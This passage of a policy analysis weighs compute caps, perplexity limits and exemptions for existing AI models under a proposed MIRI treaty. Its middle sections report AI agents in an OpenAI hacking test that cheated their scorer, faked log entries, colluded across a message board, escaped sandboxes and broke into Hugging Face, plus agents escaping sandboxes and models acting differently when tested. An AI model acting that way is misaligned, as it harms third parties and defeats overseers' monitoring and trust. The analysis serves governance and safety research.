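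MIRI's cap of 10^24, by contrast, would put nearly every leading model over the limit, along with cheaper ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean a half or a tenth of that amount, but a Claude model would have to use less than a hundredth to fall below MIRI's cap. A few of the smallest models on the market may fall below it. With a cap this low, the exemption decides whether people can keep almost all of the AI they now use.

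A cap of 10^25 FLOP falls in between, and Anthropic's statement is not enough to place most recent Claude models above or below it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked legislators to lower such thresholds to 10^25, a milder use of the number than a cap. A law that uses 10^26 alone could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

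Anthropic did not say which models were above 10^26. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that a statement about "most" models allows for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models would need an exemption even under a cap of 10^26.

Anthropic's figure covers training a model but not all the experiments that came before. Kaplan says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute. If an agreement did not count the compute used to produce synthetic data, a company could use a very large model to write training data for a smaller one. This would pass on much of what the large model learned without adding to the smaller model's compute total.

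backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If a frontier model takes less compute than people assumed, a smaller and more easily hidden cluster can train one. Another commenter on the post concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had thought, so a pause could not last as long. This is an argument for a low cap, which would put more existing models above the line.

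### How soon a smaller training run could catch up

Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow for a new model. Algorithmic progress reduces this advantage. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of k each year, a new model trained at the cap would match the older one after log(500)/log(k) years.

Researchers disagree about the factor. Scher and colleagues use three, which comes from historical data that Anson Ho and others published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six. It combines about 40 tests into a single capability score for each of around 200 models, then uses data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement at the frontier came from larger training runs and how much from better software.

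| Model to match | Compute relative to the cap | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 21 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| A model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 500 times | 5.7 | 3.5 |

The years are counted from when a developer trained the older model. xAI released Grok 4 in mid-2025, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match it around the start of 2029 at the faster rate and early in 2031 at the slower one. By the same calculation, a developer could already match DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, without exceeding the cap.

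These dates are rough because the calculation assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven. The calculation also assumes that a method which saves compute in a very large run saves as much in a small one. Ho and colleagues add that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them overall, which would distort any estimate based on test scores.

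The answer also depends on which model a developer is trying to match. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that people did not consider Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because xAI lacked some of its rivals' better algorithms. A developer with those algorithms would need less than the full 500-fold saving to match Grok 4, so it could catch up earlier than the table suggests.

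Progress may have sped up in 2026, which neither estimate covers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures from OpenAI on how well its models predict text. The models' error had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs can also improve predictions, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast. But Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. If the compute needed now falls tenfold each year, a capped run would match Grok 4 in 2.7 years.

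All of these figures assume that research into more efficient training continues, but the MIRI draft would restrict it. If the restrictions took effect two years after Grok 4 was trained and worked perfectly, Grok 4 would keep its remaining advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what used to take 9 × 10^24 if efficiency had tripled each year, or 3.6 × 10^25 if it had risen sixfold each year. Grok 4's training compute would still be about 56 times that amount in the first case and 14 times in the second.

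No ban is likely to stop all research. If secret or unrecognised work still improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year, closing the remaining gap would take another 10 years in the first case and about six and a half in the second. Lawful developers might start further behind than these figures assume, because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret and the agreement might not require them to share those methods.

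A research ban weakens the argument that withdrawing an old model achieves little because someone can soon replace it. If the ban is effective, nobody can lawfully replace the largest models, so keeping or withdrawing them has lasting consequences. Supporters of the MIRI draft cannot defend the exemption for Grok 4 by saying that others will soon catch up, since the draft is designed to prevent that.

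### What training compute says about present danger

Training compute is most useful for comparing the capabilities of models that developers built at about the same time, with similar methods and for similar purposes. A developer who repeats a training recipe with ten times the compute can expect a stronger model. The comparison is much weaker for models built several years apart. A compute cap would treat GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the same as a model trained with equal compute in March 2026, even though the newer model would benefit from three years of better algorithms. Those improvements would be worth 27 times as much compute if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, and 216 times if it were sixfold.

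Training compute also doesn't indicate what a developer trained a model to do, what tools it can use, or how well its safeguards work. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video. Their compute figures are speculative, but if they are right, a rollback at that level would withdraw these video generators along with language models that can write software or plan an experiment.

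Whether a model is above or below the cap is therefore weak evidence of whether it is dangerous now. Anthropic's disclosure is an example, since some frontier models used less compute than Grok-3 did in early 2025. A drafter who uses compute to choose which models need testing should also include recent models trained with less compute, because better methods may have made them more capable than older, larger models.

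### Perplexity as an alternative measure

OpenAI's proposed limits would be based on perplexity, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends for comparing models from different companies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its perplexity is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, which is the model's loss.

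OpenAI measured its models on text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

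Perplexity has some advantages over a FLOP count. It improves with better algorithms as well as more chips, so a limit on it would not need constant revision as research advances. Unlike many tests, it does not soon reach a maximum score. Developers can also measure it after pre-training, before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent. But they cannot know it for certain before training starts, whereas they can calculate FLOP in advance.

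A perplexity limit would also separate existing models from future ones at a different point than a compute cap. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If governments set the limit at 0.70, none of the OpenAI models with published scores would violate it, so the company would not need an exemption for them. By contrast, even GPT-4 would be over a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP. The 0.70 limit is only an illustration, because Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be.

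Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), so it was better at predicting text. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. 机器之心 explains that a limit between the two losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

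Kaplan also thinks developers could easily distort the measure. They could change how they adjust the model in the last part of pre-training, or train it partly on a different objective, and get a worse loss score without harming the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the company would lose no money. To get a worse score on tests of practical ability, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

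Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit preventing companies from improving pre-training would probably lead them to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. He believes this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in how the training rewards a model can teach it to chase high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic compared four recent models with the same post-training process. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test.

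There is also an opposing risk. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that monitoring models will improve too. The evidence so far does not show which risk is greater.

More basically, companies are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have lower error per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit. Measuring error per character would remove this problem, but companies would also have to use the same test text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still sees value in comparing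 successive models from one company, even if nobody can yet compare one company with another.

Some of these objections have less force for existing models. A developer cannot change how it pre-trained a finished model, and an inspector with access to the original pre-trained version could measure its loss on text the developer had never seen. The inspector would still learn little about what reinforcement learning had added. A FLOP count can include the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it misses improvements in algorithms, which loss reflects. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add tests of the finished model, such as whether it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to test developers' strongest internal models before release.

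## Testing whether existing models are safe enough to leave in use

MIRI's argument for leaving existing models in use depends on how capable those models are. In 2025 MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Developers have since built much stronger models, so a drafter has to know what "the relevant sense" means and whether MIRI's judgment still holds at the end of 2026.

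### What MIRI means by dangerous

Scher and colleagues describe two kinds of model for which a cap on training would no longer be enough. The first kind could be used to cause catastrophic harm through inference, by anyone able to run it, without any further training. The second kind could automate a substantial part of AI development, and might discover more efficient algorithms that would help developers make up for the chips they couldn't get under an agreement.

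Most of the harm that people attribute to AI today neither threatens civilisation nor brings superintelligence closer. A chatbot does real damage when it gives bad medical advice, writes convincing scam emails or puts translators out of work, but governments can respond to such harms with ordinary laws, so a treaty against superintelligence need not cover them.

Scher and colleagues write that if either kind of dangerous model exists, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than those in their draft. The draft bans some AI research, and a company that used an existing model to do that research would presumably break the rule. But inspectors would have trouble catching it, because they can tell whether someone is training a new model much more easily than they can tell what an existing one is being used for. Chips run inference whether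 the model is helping with homework or designing a better training algorithm.

MIRI bases its judgment on what models can do and does not assume that they behave well. Scher and colleagues cite cases of models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and conclude that nobody could trust such systems not to disempower humanity if the systems had the capacity. They accept today's models because they think the models lack that capacity, so a more capable model might not qualify for an exemption even if it behaved no worse than its predecessors.

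Even in 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote only that, as of August, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence through inference. MIRI also noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The draft's list of definitions does not include catastrophic harm, so a drafter would have to decide how much damage qualifies.

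One way to judge later events fairly is to use a standard written before they happened. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, listed tripwire capabilities, which are abilities that should prompt a response when a model acquires them. They included dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious new software flaws, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

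### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

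Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents assigned one another work and did things that none could have done alone.

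The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, which they expected a grader to read. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data or its products. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

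A break-in at one company is much less serious than a catastrophe. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and no customer uses its models the way they were used in this test. The incident is therefore weak evidence against keeping chatbots in use, which is the main purpose of an exemption.

The incident is stronger evidence against leaving developers free to run their most capable models internally. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day. OpenAI did not notice signs of the Hugging Face attack until 19 July,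 six days after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI had already trained the prototype, so an exemption based on a cut-off date would let the company keep running it internally.

METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and the investigators say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, but METR says OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

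The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the attack led OpenAI to slow its work on frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

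### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, which it describes as an effort to secure the world's most critical software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's hacking ability as one of the main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn software flaws into attack tools and then combine those tools into a complete attack.

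The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

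The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Some of the earlier comparisons had used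 a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests so easy that both models came close to the maximum score.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in free use of the model. With that much searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

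Mythos Preview probably meets Carnegie's description of a model that dramatically speeds up the exploitation of software flaws, but that alone does not meet MIRI's condition, which requires catastrophic harm. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The damage would depend partly on how quickly they adapted.

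Letting a model "stay in use" could also mean letting more people use it. Anthropic initially judged Mythos Preview too risky for general release, but a treaty that bans only training would let the company release it to everyone the day after the cut-off date. Evidence that a few hundred trusted engineers can use a model safely would not show that the public can.

### AI that speeds up AI research

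The most important evidence against MIRI's 2025 judgment comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, which included staff interviews and was published on 5 November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year. METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

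METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup in progress, but the published version leaves out the supporting evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026. If the total speedup is 0.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.7 times the old rate, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 times with METR's lowest estimate of total progress and about 2.5 times with its highest.

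Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7. They had not expected such a large effect so soon, so they moved their forecasts earlier. They now think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

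Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company would reach it if capabilities advanced at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI was a plausible cause. In a filing to American regulators, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

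It is harder to tell how much of the recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's models is due to AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to do better than this one. A catch-up of this kind would be a one-off gain and would be little evidence of what existing models can do for researchers.

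Faster research could help people get around a compute cap. In one of the outcomes calculated for Grok 4, secret research under an agreement would let developers catch up with an old frontier model in ten years. If existing models made that research 1.7 times as fast, it would take about six. This probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic has many skilled researchers and vast compute for experiments, and a secret laboratory would have much less of both. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the same models would help a small team with few chips.

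*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also warns that someone who stole a model capable of AI research could have it improve itself or other systems, and that governments might be slow to notice. The paper treats the arrival of models with strong research ability as a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready. Kaplan has a similar concern and argues that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

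So far AI has sped up Anthropic's research without replacing its researchers. Whether that counts as "substantially" automating AI development depends on the threshold a drafter sets. But the available evidence suggests that the best models of late 2026 already substantially advance the creation of superintelligence through inference. Scher and colleagues could reasonably assume in August 2025 that existing models could not do this, but that assumption is no longer reasonable. The same evidence gives no reason to worry about GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, which are far weaker.

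### The argument from track record

A simpler defence of existing models is that people have used them for years without a catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, in March 2023. If it could easily cause a disaster, someone would probably have found out by now.

A model's record in public use is good evidence about dangers that any user could cause on an ordinary day. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them are malicious, so their attempts test the models on a much larger scale than any laboratory could. The record is weaker evidence about dangers that need rare conditions, such as a skilled attacker with a lot of money or hundreds of agents working together with their safeguards off.

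Four years without a catastrophe are also too few to rule out a low yearly risk. As an illustration, if leaving all of today's models in use carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through four years safely would still be 81 percent. We should therefore expect four quiet years whether the risk is 5 percent or zero. Over a 20-year halt, however, a 5 percent yearly risk would mean a 64 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

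The most capable models have the shortest track records. Mythos Preview is eight months old and has never been available to the public. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is little evidence that Mythos Preview is safe, since Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws.

The record of a hosted model also depends on safeguards, since its developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards do block requests, sometimes including legitimate ones. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained malicious code. The team instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers.

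A hosted model's good safety record reflects both the model and its safeguards. That record could end if the developer relaxed the safeguards to save money or if someone stole the weights, and both are real possibilities during a halt lasting decades. An exemption that let the model stay in use without requiring the safeguards would rely on evidence from conditions that might not last.

Open-weight models provide a more direct test because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek-R1 has been available since January 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. This is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is tolerable, with or without safeguards, but much weaker evidence about far more capable hosted models.

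Some dangers may also appear only after years of use. MIRI (2024) told an American government agency that nobody had a method for ruling out capabilities even after training, because new ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools can reveal abilities that testers missed. Events in 2026 support this. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulated network, a model of an industrial site, when AISI first tested it, but Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners later succeeded in three of ten attempts. Testers who examined OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have seen what hundreds of them could do together.

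A model's safety record should also include near misses. An airline whose pilots kept landing on the wrong runway would have a safety problem even if it had never had a fatal crash. The dozens of incidents that METR has documented make the absence of a catastrophe less reassuring, though they do not prove that one is coming.

### Findings that would favour withdrawal

Someone who favours an exemption can accept all of these facts. They would argue that the year's worst incident involved an unreleased prototype with its safeguards off, and that Anthropic noticed the danger of Mythos Preview before releasing it and limited access. They would add that the research speed-up depends on a large company's staff and chips, which an agreement would put under supervision, and that ordinary customers have kept using the public versions of these models without disaster.

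Supporters of a rollback look at the same facts and ask what the model could do if its owner, a thief or a hostile government used it without restraint. A real company's defences failed against AI agents, and the developer running those agents missed several warnings. Developers already use their best models to build better ones. MIRI tolerated existing models on the grounds that they are too weak to be dangerous in these ways, but that reason gets less convincing with each new generation.

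These readings differ mainly because supporters of an exemption judge a model as a product, with safeguards and a company watching over it, while supporters of a rollback judge the weights by themselves. Judging the product makes more sense for a hosted model during a halt of a year or two. The weights matter more if the halt may last decades, because nobody can promise that today's safeguards and security will still be in place.

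One finding that would strengthen the case for withdrawing a model is that it can break into well-defended systems without human help. AISI plans to test models against networks with active monitoring and a real-time response to attacks, which would provide much better evidence than its current simulations. Success in these tests would be especially worrying if the model's weights were poorly protected.

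A repeat of the Hugging Face attack with production guardrails switched on would also count heavily against an exemption. OpenAI's main defence is that these guardrails would have caught the agents. If agents got past them and attacked another company, the developer would have little basis for claiming that it could run the model safely.

For biological weapons, the most useful evidence would come from a controlled comparison between novices using a model with its safeguards removed and novices using only a search engine. If the first group did much better at the difficult steps, a drafter would have a reason to withdraw the model that did not depend on superintelligence. The companies currently say they cannot rule this out. That uncertainty is a reason to run the comparison, but not enough reason to withdraw every model.

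Evaluators still need to measure how much an existing model speeds up AI research by a small team with limited compute. If the speed-up is large, the model could undermine the cap even if inspectors controlled nearly all the world's chips. If the speed-up depends on running thousands of large experiments, chip monitoring would already limit the danger, and the model could stay in use for other purposes.

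If inspectors could reliably tell when someone was using a model for banned research, governments could forbid that use and allow the others. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring will become harder as models improve and might become impossible. If inspectors repeatedly failed to spot banned research in a trial, that would be a strong argument for withdrawing the models best at such research, even if those models had never harmed anyone.

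None of these findings would justify withdrawing every model above the cap, since Mythos Preview failing a test is almost no evidence about whether a chatbot from 2023 is safe. An inspector with limited time should begin with the newest and most capable models.

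## Checking whether an exempt model can keep gaining capability

The owner of a finished model can still make it more capable in several ways, and a cap on training compute covers only some of them. Testing the model on the cut-off date therefore shows only what it can do on that date. An exemption is based on the assumption that the model's capabilities will stay roughly the same for as long as the agreement lasts, because nobody may pre-train a stronger version.

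| Change | How it works | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The owner trains the model further | Banned above 10^23 FLOP per run |
| More inference compute | The model reasons for longer, or many copies work at once | No limit |
| Better tools and agent software | Other programs let the model act and check its work | No limit |
| Training a smaller model on its outputs | The smaller model imitates the larger one's answers | Limits on the new training run only |
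| Enlargement | The owner adds parameters and resumes training | Limited, but the text leaves unclear which limit applies |
| AI research | The model helps to find better training methods | Banned, but hard to detect |

### Improvement without better pre-training

The best public evidence that models can improve greatly after pre-training comes from Kaplan's response to OpenAI. He compared models with nearly equal pre-training loss. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index differed widely, according to 机器之心's report of his charts.

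| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude losses cannot be compared with the OpenAI ones.

Anthropic released the three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. In those eight months the index rose by 10.5 points while the pre-training loss stayed the same. That roughly matches the 15 points a year that METR measured for this period. At that pace, Anthropic would have needed about a year and a half to match OpenAI's gain of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

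The comparison doesn't prove that post-training alone produced these gains. Two models can have the same loss without sharing a pre-trained model. The o1 and o3 models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more inference compute than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, but we can't separate its effect from that of the longer reasoning using these scores. The distinction hardly matters to someone drafting a cap, since neither reinforcement learning nor longer reasoning requires a new pre-training run.

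Progress across the industry fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies began to build reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing suggests a connection, though other things changed in those years too.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build smarter systems, even if a perplexity limit stayed in force. The proposal they analysed leaves post-training unrestricted. Because the MIRI draft limits post-training, how far existing models could improve under it depends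 on how much a developer can achieve with 10^23 FLOP.

### What the post-training limit allows

The limit is 0.1 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 2.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24 FLOP), and 0.02 percent for Grok 4. By this measure, the limit is strictest for the largest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous.

Small percentages can still allow a lot of training. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP would let Meta train Llama 3.1-405B on another 41 billion tokens, or roughly 30 billion words. That is more than enough to fine-tune it on a whole profession's literature. A smaller model could be trained on far more text with the same compute.

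Reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently because the model has to write many attempts at each problem and may learn only from whether each one succeeded. DeepSeek's work in January 2025 gives a rough idea of the amounts. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total for R1 is around 10^24 higher, but both figures are rounded, so the difference could be much smaller. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on top of nearly 2.8 million for V3. If the chips performed the same number of operations per hour in both stages, the extra training took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

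DeepSeek exceeded MIRI's limit by either estimate, though not by much according to the lower one. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and R1, the model this training produced, solved 80 percent. If reinforcement learning has become at least twice as efficient since then, an owner could now achieve a similar improvement without exceeding 10^23 FLOP.

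The largest companies use far more compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. If that split applies to Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total training compute, reinforcement learning took about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times MIRI's limit. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure, but 机器之心 reports that the company runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. So the limit would rule out post-training on the scale of the biggest recent projects but still allow something close to the step from V3 to R1.

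The draft also leaves some doubt about which compute to count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and they name reinforcement learning as an example. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts the model learns from, which is technically inference. The definition probably includes this compute, but a developer could argue that only the parameter updates count. Drafters should settle this in the text, because the two readings could give very different totals.

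### One run or a lifetime total

Article IV of the draft bans "any post-training run exceeding" the limit. Neither the ban nor the definitions require successive runs on the same model to be added together. A company could update an exempt model every three months, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, without any single run breaking the rule. After ten years, it would have used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training, more than three times the limit for training a new model.

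Inspectors would know about these updates because they must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. They could refuse approval once the total compute looked too high, but the draft gives them no threshold. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, so nobody would have the records to calculate a total.

A limit on total training since the cut-off date would have to count training done on earlier versions of the model as well as the current one. This is practical for a hosted model with one owner. It is less practical for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may train their own copies and publish the results, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not know how much training it has had.

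A fixed lifetime total would also eventually leave people with an outdated model that nobody could repair. Over a halt of several decades, the owner would need to correct security flaws and teach the model about new laws, medicines and software, and this training would use up the allowance. The Technical Body could approve extra maintenance training as one of its exceptions, after testing whether the update had made the model more capable.

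The draft also restricts training techniques, which may matter more than the numerical limit. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the approved list, so an owner could not apply a newly discovered method of reinforcement learning at that scale. Scher and colleagues write that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that it might come with little warning.

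MIRI's definition of post-training also avoids a problem that Kaplan raises about limits on pre-training. He expects that companies under such a limit might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, blurring the line between the two. Under MIRI's draft, both kinds of training count as post-training for an existing model, so relabelling one as the other would not change how it is classified.

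### More inference and better tools

A model's owner can let it think for longer without changing its parameters. The model can work through a problem step by step, make many attempts and keep the best one, or divide the job among many copies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the same model solved 23 percent of AIME problems when it answered directly, 61 percent when it reasoned first, and 80 percent with many parallel attempts and a way of choosing among them.

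Longer projects can benefit too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

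A training cap has no effect on any of this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most governments were writing AI rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the path to more capable systems, while companies were turning to reasoning at inference. The warning about inference holds even though the rapid gains of 2026 contradict Caputo's view that pre-training might be reaching its limits. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that developers may come to depend less on large training runs, and concede that their agreement relies on developers continuing to need them.

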